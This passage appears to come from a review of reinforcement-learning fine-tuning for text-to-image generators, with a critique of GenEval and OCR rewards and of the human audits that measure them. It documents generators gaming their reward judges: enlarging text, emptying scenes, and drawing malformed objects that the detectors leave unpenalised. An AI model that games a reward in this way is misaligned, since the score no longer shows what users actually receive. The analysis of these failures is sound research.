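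*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports training almost 30 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on GenEval. It learns from comparisons within a group and does not need the probability of each step, so it can do without the random sampler. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses deterministic sampling, with a different estimate of a picture's probability, and reaches 0.96. The random steps were therefore not necessary, since different starting noises already supply some variety. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) reaches 0.94 with a generator that needs only four steps per picture.

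These scores are hard to compare because the same method gets different results in different papers. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) retrained Flow-GRPO on 8 GPUs (the original used 24) and got 0.94. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports a score of 0.92 for Flow-GRPO after 4,800 training steps.

| Method | GenEval score reported by its developers | Scores in other papers |
|---|---|---|
| *STAR* | 0.976 | |
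| *PromptRL*, with rewriting | 0.97 | |
| *Rethinking the Design Space* | 0.96 | |
| *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* | 0.96 | |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 |
| *SGA-Flow-GRPO* | 0.95 | |

The scores other papers report for DiffusionNFT vary even more, from 0.88 in *PromptRL* to 0.95 in *Rethinking the Design Space*. Differences in training length, image size and number of steps probably explain much of this gap. A lead of one or two points over a rival's published score is smaller than the gap, so it is weak evidence of a better method.

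The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. In *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, the original generator scored 0.63 with classifier-free guidance and 0.27 without it, while the trained one scored 0.95 with guidance and 0.94 without it. A paper could therefore truthfully report the gain as either 32 or 67 points. Training also made guidance almost unnecessary, which saves computation.

### What "verifiable" means when the verifier is a detector

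Liu and colleagues class GenEval as a verifiable reward, unlike model-based rewards such as PickScore. In language-model training, a verifiable reward usually comes from a program that checks a math answer or runs code. GenEval only partly fits this description, because it applies exact rules to the output of trained networks. If a prompt asks for three apples, a program can check whether the detected count is three, but that count is a detector's estimate. In one example from *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026), GenEval recognized a bus in two pictures, but its color classifier accepted only one of them as green. Checking written text in an image raises the same difficulty, because a model has to read the letters before a program can compare them with the prompt.

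Exact programs can be exploited too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only the tests visible to the model, or that accepts whatever the code prints, can reward code that doesn't do its job. It proposes searching the checker for such defects before training. A programmer who finds one can usually fix it. A detector's errors are harder to remove because they don't come from a particular line of code, and retraining the detector may replace old errors with new ones, as happened when Freiberger and colleagues modified CLIP.

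The search would still be useful for image judges. Hong and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one clean and one with visible defects such as malformed objects. The detector Grounding DINO often gave both the same score. A test like this can show, before anyone pays for training, which defects a reward will fail to discourage.

GenEval also rejects correct pictures. People accepted 96.7% of one untuned generator's pictures, while GenEval accepted only 82.1%. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites this gap as a reason not to interpret a score below 0.95 as a lack of faithfulness.

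GenEval gives the same picture the same score every time, whereas Xie and colleagues got different ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from one run to the next. Consistent scores make experiments easier to repeat and training more stable, but they also make it easier for the generator to learn the detector's errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of groups, while a detector that always miscounts touching apples pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

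## 2025–2026: what trained generators exploit in their judges

A GenEval score of 0.95 means that a generator satisfies the detector, but it doesn't measure what else training changed in the pictures. Several groups have since looked for those changes by tracking scores not used in training, asking people to vote and inspecting the pictures. They found that different judges changed generators in different ways, and that some of the damage barely affected the scores developers use to check for it.

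### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues ran four experiments with the same generator, Janus-Pro, each with a different reward. The rewards were the detector Grounding DINO; the human-preference score HPS; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Training took three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps. During training, they tracked eight scores: the three individual rewards, a beauty predictor, PickScore, DeQA, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

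| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Look of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, beauty | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated color |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, beauty, DeQA | Simple scenes, objects in the center |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, beauty, DeQA | Simple scenes, objects in the center |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both rewards, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still saturated and unrealistic |

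PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS plots stop after 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterward.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same split with a VQA-based reward, a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on the preference score HPSv3 raised that score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training it for as long on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve the preference scores. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

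Hong and colleagues call this mismatch between scores a direct sign of reward hacking, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from the mismatch alone. A beauty predictor and a detector measure different things, and drawing the right objects in a plainer scene may be a reasonable tradeoff. The mismatch does show that a rising reward is weak evidence about the rest of the picture.

Agreement between two scores can also mislead. When Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on the detector raised the ORM score too, which they attribute to both judges' emphasis on recognizable objects. Anyone using ORM as a held-out judge would have taken the rise as confirmation, even though training on ORM produces the same stripped-down scenes.

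The larger model also had more to lose. These are the realism scores that GPT-4o gave on the WISE benchmark:

| Training reward | Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Every reward made the small model's images more realistic, at least in GPT-4o's judgment, but HPS and the detector made the large model's images less realistic. A weak generator probably has so much room to improve that almost any sensible reward helps. That would also fit *DanceGRPO*'s finding that preference training raised GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and lowered them for FLUX.

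### Ties on broken objects

Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. They included the bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues ran a range of judges on their human-labeled pairs of clean and defective pictures, 202 in all. The table shows which picture each judge scored higher.

| Judge | Clean picture | Tie | Defective picture |
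|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Beauty predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The detector and ORM gave the clean and defective pictures the same score more than 70% of the time. A detector only has to decide whether a region looks enough like a racket, and a racket with a warped frame usually does. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave the clean picture 0.60 and the defective one 1.0.

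In training like Flow-GRPO's, a tie neither discourages nor encourages the defect. When the detector scored the two pictures differently, it scored the clean one higher 46 times out of 59. Hong and colleagues describe the defects as a loophole that the generator exploits. But their counts are at least as consistent with a milder explanation, in which training moves the generator far from its original state, objects become malformed in the process, and the reward does not prevent it.

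HPS has a different problem. It always prefers one picture, but its choices between clean and defective ones are close to coin tosses. So are DeQA's, probably because a sharp, well-lit picture of a hand with seven fingers has none of the distortion or damaged texture that DeQA looks for. ImageReward was the best of the existing judges, and even it chose the defective picture in 62 pairs. (Hong and colleagues went on to build a judge specifically for such defects, which got 161 pairs right.)

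### Text that takes over the picture

Text rendering gives a clearer view of a generator adapting to its judge, because people can read the words for themselves. A program for optical character recognition (OCR) reads the picture, and the reward that Liu and colleagues defined for Flow-GRPO is

max(1 − edits / characters requested, 0)

where "edits" is the smallest number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct what the program read. If the prompt asks for "speed" and the program reads "sped", the reward is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. An average of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the signs are spelled correctly.

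In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO to compare it with their own method of the same name. As the OCR score rose, the text in the images became larger, bolder and more upright, until it filled much of the picture. For one prompt that included a map, the model produced a giant banner and no map.

One of their examples also shows how the judge rewards large, straight lettering. In one picture, the words were correct to a human reader but slanted, and the OCR program scored them only 0.50. Flow-GRPO's picture for the same prompt had large, straight lettering and scored 1.0, so the generator gained half a point of reward without improving its spelling.

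Twenty-one people then compared four pictures for each of 20 prompts: one from the untuned FLUX.1-dev, one from GDRO and two from Flow-GRPO at different points in training. For each set, they chose a winner on text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie among the trained versions.

| Generator | OCR score | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
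| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Further training raised the OCR score from 0.87 to 0.95, but people mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the two versions. The later version won 8% of the quality votes, while the model that had never been trained on text won 33%. The gain up to 0.87 was real, since the untuned model almost never won on text accuracy.

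The format exaggerates Flow-GRPO's defeat somewhat. Two of the four pictures came from the same training run and probably looked alike, so they would have split the votes of people who liked that style. Together they won 26% of the quality votes, still less than the untuned model's share. On match to the prompt, their combined share was 26.4%, practically the same as the untuned model's 26.7%. These votes therefore don't show that Flow-GRPO made the match worse overall, but it failed to come out ahead even though, eight times out of ten, people could see that the words in its pictures were as good as any other model's. The study also covers only 20 prompts, and the developers of a competing method ran it.

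*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a milder trade-off for Stable Diffusion 3. Training with an OCR reward, using a method designed to resist reward hacking, improved the match to the prompt but still made the pictures slightly less attractive.

### A score that rises while the picture empties

Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on the GenEval reward. As the score rose, the pictures lost detail and came to resemble flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to one another. They rated both sets of pictures with UnifiedReward, which scores prompt alignment, coherence and style separately from 1 to 5.

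| FLUX.1-dev | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, untuned | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| Text prompts, OCR score 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Text prompts, OCR score 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |
| GenEval prompts, untuned | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval prompts, GenEval score 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| GenEval prompts, GenEval score 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |

Coherence and style fell for both tasks. Alignment on the text prompts rose and then dropped below its starting point, but on the GenEval prompts it kept rising, even as the pictures turned into flat drawings.

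Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the prompts specify. A typical text-rendering prompt describes an invitation card with embossed gold lettering, shadowy symbols and a dark, elegant border. If the lettering grows until the symbols and border are gone, the picture no longer matches the prompt, and a competent judge can detect the mismatch. A typical GenEval prompt is "A photo of two trains". It doesn't specify a station, weather or light, so a picture can lose all of these and match the prompt just as well. A flat drawing of two trains fails only the request for a photo, which GenEval doesn't check.

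Even a held-out judge that measured faithfulness perfectly would pass the empty pictures on prompts this short. The loss shows up only if the judge also rates quality or the test prompts describe whole scenes.

To combine faithfulness and quality in one number, Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by UnifiedReward's average minus 3, then add 0.2. For GenEval they leave out the alignment mark, for the reason above. On this scale the untuned model scores 0.465. Flow-GRPO scores 0.476 when its GenEval score is 0.85, but 0.464 when it is 0.89. By this measure, the last four points on GenEval cancelled the whole benefit of training. The exact break-even point means little, because it depends on the choice to subtract 3. UnifiedReward is also imprecise, since it gave the clean and defective pictures the same score in 92 of 202 pairs.

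Flow-GRPO's algorithm is not the only cause of the problem. When Wang and colleagues loosened the term in their own method that keeps the trained model close to the original, the model reached an OCR score of 0.85 after about 100 steps. The words looked right, but the pictures had stripes across them and their quality had collapsed.

### "Very little reward hacking"

When Liu and colleagues introduced Flow-GRPO, they reported that "very little reward hacking occurred". The later studies that seem to contradict this tested different things.

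| Study | Generator | KL penalty weight | Where training stopped | Prompts used to check quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.04 | GenEval 0.95, OCR 0.92 | DrawBench |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | GenEval 0.95, OCR 0.93 | DrawBench |
| *GDRO* | FLUX.1-dev | Not given | GenEval 0.85 and 0.89, OCR 0.87 and 0.95 | GenEval and text prompts |
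| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro | Not given | After about 3,000 steps | WISE and others |

Stopping too late can't be the main explanation, because FLUX.1-dev had lost much of its detail at a GenEval score of 0.85, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium kept its quality scores at 0.95. The KL penalty is a more likely explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained without it, their model reached the same reward but produced badly damaged pictures, so their claim holds only for a run with a well-chosen penalty. If the runs on FLUX.1-dev used a weak penalty or none, the results agree with that ablation. A penalty of 0.04 may also be the wrong strength for FLUX.1-dev.

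A later paper makes the dependence on the penalty look more serious. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), written in part by five of Flow-GRPO's developers, reports that Flow-GRPO quickly enters a phase in which the training score keeps rising while a separate "gold" score declines. The team worked with both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They list a heavy KL penalty among the known remedies but object that it can slow real improvement as well as the reward. Developers who want faster improvement therefore have a reason to weaken the one safeguard on which the original claim rests.

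The choice of test prompts matters too. Liu and colleagues measured quality on DrawBench, which is a good test of whether training damaged the generator in general but would not detect a generator that had learned to draw flat, empty scenes only for prompts like GenEval's. Wang and colleagues measured quality on the task's own prompts, where this flaw would be most visible.

Liu and colleagues' quality scores are weaker evidence than they first appear. DeQA barely changed in the run with the penalty, but the 202 pairs showed that DeQA can't tell a clean picture from one with malformed objects, and that the beauty predictor does slightly worse than chance. ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which are better at detecting such defects, both rose, so the claim has some support. "Very little" seems fair for that one generator with that one setting, but the scores don't establish it for the method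 in general.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, compared the published versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and one of their prompts shows the penalty's effect. Given "a purple bear", the untuned generator draws a purple toy. GenEval's detector has separate categories for "bear" and "teddy bear", so it rejects all of these pictures. The version trained with the penalty still draws the toy and fails, while the version trained without it draws the kind of bear that the detector accepts, always in the same pale style.

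Here the unpenalized generator raised its score by abandoning a reading of the prompt that most people would accept. When Zhang and Liu told the detector to look for a teddy bear, all the toy pictures passed. The penalty prevented the exploit, but it would also have held back a real correction, such as one for the prompt "a brown orange", for which the generator tends to draw an orange-colored fruit.

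### Whether the requested content is there

All these failures are called reward hacking, but they affect users differently. In some cases the image contains what the user asked for but is worse in other ways, while in others the judge rewards the image for something it doesn't contain.

Much of what Flow-GRPO's generator learned about position is a real improvement. Zhang and Liu counted a picture as correct only if it met every requirement with exactly the right number of objects. By that rule, success on position prompts rose from 16% to 94%. They then looked at the 31 position prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", that the untuned generator had failed in all 32 attempts. Among pictures in which the detector found both objects, the arrangement was correct only 5% of the time before training and 98% after, so easier detection can't explain the difference.

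The same study found that training did not exploit GenEval's leniency about extra objects. The gap between scores under GenEval's rule and the strict one shrank from 13 points to 3, when exploitation should have widened it. This is probably because the training reward, unlike the benchmark, requires the exact number of objects.

The turtles from 2023 are at the other extreme, with the generator writing a misspelled "six" and drawing eight animals. A subtler case comes from Chinese text. An OCR program tends to recognize a character even if some strokes are wrong. *TextVerifier* (2026) describes training Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO on a reward that only checks whether the text can be recognized. The share of correctly formed characters rose only from 0.812 to 0.822. Adding a check of the characters' shapes brought it to 0.915, so the recognition reward alone had left many fixable errors in place.

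Larger generators trained on broader rewards exploit them in other ways. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev on real users' prompts. In 205 cases where an early version had done badly, they found two recurring faults. The model put garbled writing into pictures whose prompts asked for no text, for example on a napkin, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. They attribute both to the preference part of the reward.

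Rewarding faithfulness can lead a generator to add objects that the prompt didn't call for. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on a checklist and a preference score added a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such extra objects make the requested ones easier for the judge to recognize. The judge answers yes to a question like "Are there toys in the image?" more confidently when the image includes a wooden horse than when the only toys are shapes in steam.

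The table sorts the cases by how much of the request survives.

| What the generator does | Reward | Is the requested content there? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a number instead of drawing that many animals | Description by a vision-language model | No |
| Leaves strokes wrong in Chinese characters | OCR | Only approximately |
| Draws warped, duplicated or merged objects | Preference, detector, ORM | Recognizable but wrong |
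| Replaces a requested art style with photorealism | Mainly preference | The objects are, the style isn't |
| Enlarges text until it crowds out the scene | OCR | The words are, much of the scene isn't |
| Adds solid toys to toys made of steam | Checklist and preference | Yes, but the addition breaks the "only" |
| Adds garbled writing | Mainly preference | Yes, with something unrequested |
| Turns scenes into flat drawings | GenEval | Yes, apart from "a photo" |
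| Centers a few objects in a simple scene | Detector, ORM | Yes |
| Replaces a toy bear with the detector's kind of bear | GenEval without a KL penalty | Yes, before and after |

People who check a picture against its prompt, element by element, will catch the cases near the top of the table. They will miss most of those near the bottom, which they could detect only by comparing the picture with the untuned generator's. Whether they catch the cases in the middle depends on how detailed the prompt is.

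The behaviors in the bottom rows can do harm even when the content is present. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev on the checklist alone, which averages 18 questions per prompt and covers style and scenery as well as objects. The pictures lost detail, and some also lost the requested style and scenery. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared them with the untuned generator's pictures on 1,000 prompts and preferred the trained generator's only 37% of the time, as did GPT-5.4. Both are automatic judges that weighed overall quality along with faithfulness, and in both comparisons the extra faithfulness did not make up for the lost quality.

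## December 2025 onward: human audits show GenEval saturated and its judge out of date

By late 2025 Flow-GRPO had reached 0.95 on GenEval, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the strongest commercial generators, scored about 0.75. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues compared GenEval's ratings with human ratings. They found that GenEval marked many correct images as wrong and that the best generators made few real mistakes on its prompts.

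### Eight generators and 23,226 annotations

The audit covered eight generators. Each generated one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and the six whose training had involved prompt rewriting also generated one from a longer, rewritten version of each prompt. Three people judged each of the 7,742 images against the original prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

The annotators answered yes or no to whether each picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Kamath and colleagues asked the second question so that annotators would keep the two issues apart, but counted only the first answer toward the human score. A picture of two dogs matches "two dogs" even if one of them has two faces, so a high human score doesn't mean the pictures are flawless. The score used the majority answer, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

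The gap in the table is the human score minus GenEval's, in points.

| Generator | People | People, rewritten | GenEval | GenEval, rewritten | Gap | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | | 44.8% | | −2.4 | |
| SDXL | 56.6% | | 53.5% | | 3.1 | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 85.9% | 69.8% | 79.2% | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 92.8% | 69.6% | 82.5% | 7.4 | 10.3 |
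| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 95.3% | 62.9% | 79.6% | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| BAGEL | 87.7% | 95.1% | 78.8% | 86.1% | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 94.8% | 81.4% | 87.2% | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 96.7% | 75.4% | 82.1% | 17.7 | 14.6 |

With the original prompts, GenEval puts Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people put it first.

With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini. The best and worst of these four are 1.9 points apart, or about ten pictures out of 553, which is too few to rank them. GenEval is therefore saturated for these generators when prompts are rewritten, although its own scores left 13 to 20 points to gain. Kamath and colleagues date the saturation to August 2024, when FLUX.1-dev came out, or earlier. But FLUX.1-dev reaches 95.3% only with rewriting. On the original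 prompts, people rejected more than a quarter of its pictures, so GenEval's prompts can still be hard for a generator without a rewriter.

### Tables, toothbrushes and COCO

In the COCO photographs used to train GenEval's detector, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. For the prompt "a dining table", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a table that the detector recognized with a confidence of 0.91. BAGEL's table looked different, and the detector labeled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so GenEval failed the picture.

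In another case, BAGEL correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector classified the toothbrush as a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest this happened because toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or in someone's hand, while birds are often in the sky. They think newer generators' images differ more from COCO's because these generators train on far more data, some of it synthetic. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a competing judge, also identifies dependence on the detector as GenEval's characteristic failure.

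It is harder to say how much of the widening gap comes from such misses. When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with people on 83% of individual pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The gaps in the table instead compare average scores. A judge can be wrong about many pictures and still get the average right if it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects. That probably happened with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For Gemini, the averages differ by 17.7 points, so GenEval can agree with people on at most 82.3% of individual pictures, a ceiling just below the original 83%.

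As generators improve, they draw fewer wrong pictures for the judge to accept by mistake, so its errors stop canceling out. Suppose GenEval always rejected 12% of correct pictures and always accepted 13% of wrong ones. If people accept a share h of a generator's pictures, the gap would be

gap = 0.12 × h − 0.13 × (1 − h)

This gives gaps of −2.4 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 8.9 for BAGEL and 10.1 for Qwen-Image, all close to the real ones on the original prompts. The audit doesn't report how often GenEval was wrong in each direction, so the two rates are guesses that happen to fit. But they show that the gap could widen a lot even if the detector judged new pictures as accurately as old ones. A gap had already appeared in GenEval's original study, where IF-XL scored 11 points higher with people than with the detector.

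The formula fails for FLUX.1-dev (5.3 points instead of 10.1) and Gemini (10.3 instead of 17.7), so the look of their pictures probably matters. With rewritten prompts, people accepted nearly the same share of pictures from BAGEL and FLUX.1-dev, yet GenEval underrated BAGEL by 9.0 points and FLUX.1-dev by 15.7, so the number of correct pictures can't explain the difference. Strictly defined, drift means that the detector makes more mistakes on newer kinds of pictures. Such drift seems real but uneven, and a generator's release date is a poor guide to how large the drift is.

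### Flow-GRPO's 95% and Gemini's 75%

Benchmark drift and over-optimization can bias a score in opposite directions. GenEval underrates Gemini, which is not known to have trained on GenEval's reward, because the detector misses objects that people can see. A generator trained on that reward can learn to avoid correct images that the detector rejects, and perhaps to produce wrong images that the detector accepts, so its GenEval score could be too high.

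On GenEval, Flow-GRPO's generator leads Gemini by about 20 points. Human judges accept 93.1% of Gemini's pictures, so Flow-GRPO could lead by at most 7 points under human judging, and it might well be behind. The GenEval lead also depends on how the prompts are worded. Rewritten prompts raised Gemini's score to 82.1% in one test and lowered Flow-GRPO's to 81% in *PromptRL*'s, although the two tests used different rewrites.

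These results do show that the two generators draw different kinds of pictures. GenEval rejects only about 5% of Flow-GRPO's pictures, so this generator can rarely draw the sort of correct pictures that lower Gemini's score by at least 17.7 points. One of Zhang and Liu's examples suggests how it avoids them. Given "a book above a laptop", the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a book lying on a laptop. GenEval passed 1 of its 128 attempts, partly because the book often hides the laptop. In the human audit's instructions, "above" means above in three-dimensional space, so people should accept the picture whenever they can still recognize the laptop. The trained generator draws the two objects apart on a plain background, and GenEval passed 31 of its 32 attempts.

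Some of the gain on position prompts may therefore come from replacing one acceptable arrangement with another that the detector handles better. Training also made pictures generated from the same prompt more alike. The average distance between them, which Zhang and Liu measured with the image model DINOv2, fell by a third overall and from 0.39 to 0.22 on position prompts.

No published study seems to have asked people how faithful the trained generator's pictures are, and only people can settle that. The audit included no generator known to have trained on GenEval's reward, and Zhang and Liu relied on the detector throughout. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the audited model most closely related to the trained generator, scored 7.4 points higher with people than on GenEval. If the same was true of the untuned Medium version, which scores 63% on GenEval, people would accept about 70% of its pictures.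 Training could then raise that share by at most 30 points, slightly less than the 32-point gain on GenEval.

### A second look at rejected pictures

Mun and colleagues examined GenEval's strictness by rechecking only the pictures it had failed. Their method EPIC, which checks and edits pictures requirement by requirement, scored 90.0% on GenEval. They gave the 227 rejected pictures to GPT-5.5, which classified 190 (83.7%) as meeting the requirements.

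GenEval had counted only two apples in a picture for "three apples", failed to find a blue carrot, and called a white baseball glove brown. The counts fit four pictures per prompt, or 2,212 in all, so it is possible to work out what the scores would be if GPT-5.5 was always right:

| Task | Rejected by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | GenEval score | Score after the second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
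| Single object | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 87.2% | 98.1% |
| Colors | 41 | 29 | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Two objects in two colors | 90 | 75 | 77.5% | 96.3% |
| Overall | 227 | 190 | 90.0% | 98.4% |

The largest correction is for prompts with two objects in two colors. GenEval has to find both objects and then classify both colors, so it has the most chances to make an error.

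The 98.4% is probably too high, because GPT-5.5 didn't check the 1,985 pictures that GenEval had accepted. Mun and colleagues also warn against reading 83.7% as the share of correct pictures that GenEval rejects. If all the accepted pictures were correct, GenEval rejected 190 of 2,175 correct pictures, or about 9%. This is consistent with the human audit, in which GenEval rejected at least 8% of the correct pictures that Qwen-Image made from rewritten prompts. GPT-5.5 is an automatic judge that also makes errors, so its audit is weaker evidence than the human one, but both indicate that GenEval is too strict.

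### Correlations near zero

A benchmark can underrate every generator and still be useful if better pictures get higher scores. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 pictures from six proprietary generators, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1. Four experts rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between each picture's average human rating, rounded to a whole number, and three automatic scores: GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ and the paper's own score, SANEval.

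| Category | GenEval | T2I-CompBench++ | SANEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.262 |
| Counting | −0.220 | −0.249 | 0.241 |
| Color | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.232 |
| Shape | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.212 |
| Texture | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Overall | −0.030 | −0.016 | 0.222 |

With an overall correlation of −0.030, GenEval's score was practically useless for predicting which of these pictures people would rate higher. The older detectors' limited vocabulary can't be the reason, because the test left out prompts with objects they can't recognize.

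Still, this is a harsher test than the one GenEval's developers designed it for. GenEval has no rules for shape or texture, so its results in those two categories mean little. It also can only pass or fail a picture, while the experts could give partial credit. The pictures were mostly good, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, which leaves less variation for any score to track. Each category has only 100 pictures, so chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.1. The correlations for counting are about −0.2, which is twice that shift below zero, and the paper doesn't explain them.

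SANEval's advantage is also fragile. With the unrounded averages, its correlation falls from 0.222 to 0.104, while the other two stay near zero (−0.027 for GenEval and −0.005 for T2I-CompBench++). Rounding discards information, so it would normally weaken a correlation slightly, but here it roughly doubles SANEval's. Ranking the pictures instead of using their scores gives SANEval a correlation of only 0.075, which is not statistically significant. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that its agreement with people is modest and depends on how one combines the ratings. The test gives reason to distrust GenEval on individual pictures from recent generators, but only weak support for replacing it with SANEval.

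### VQA models also fall behind

Replacing the detector with a VQA model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model and compared the results with human judgments on GenEval 2, their harder successor to GenEval. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a correct picture outscores an incorrect one. The last column shows Soft-TIFA, their new score, which uses a separate question for each atom.

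| VQA model | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 0.870 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 0.881 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 0.924 | 0.945 |

They also calculated the AUROC for each of the eight generators in order of release. With VQAScore, each VQA model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA. They suggest that simple questions about single atoms may depend less on what the whole picture looks like, but they don't rule out that Soft-TIFA will eventually drift too.

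The decline may also reflect the kinds of mistakes newer generators make. People found only 10 of Stable Diffusion 2.1's 400 pictures (2.5%) fully correct on GenEval 2, and the rest usually got most of their atoms wrong, so the correct ones are easy to separate. Gemini's incorrect pictures are more often near misses, with a single wrong count or position, which any judge would find harder. That would lower the AUROC for newer generators even if the VQA model could interpret their pictures perfectly well. It doesn't explain why the decline starts later for newer VQA models, so drift remains the better explanation for that. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only eight generators and three judges from one family.

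T2I-CompBench++'s judge may also be out of date. The benchmark scores color, shape and texture with BLIP-VQA, an older VQA model. Kasaei and colleagues tested BLIP-VQA on pictures from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.61 for color, 0.39 for shape and 0.69 for texture. On the recent generators' pictures, Pramanik and colleagues found correlations of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.11. The drop is large, but it isn't a precise measure of drift because the two studies used different prompts, raters and types of correlation.

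Developers of closed judges such as GPT-4o can change or withdraw them at any time, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models for this reason, along with regular checks against human judgments.

### What two or three points mean now

Papers often report beating the previous best generator by 2 or 3 points on GenEval. With rewritten prompts, the judge's error differs by 8 points between Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, whose human scores are almost equal. A 3-point gap between two different generators is therefore no evidence that the higher-scoring one follows prompts better.

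Larger leads can mislead in the same way. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports that a generator trained on GenEval's reward scored 0.87 on GenEval, beating GPT-4o's 0.84. GPT-4o is not known to have trained on this reward, and if GenEval scores GPT-4o's images too low, as it does Gemini's, people would rank GPT-4o first.

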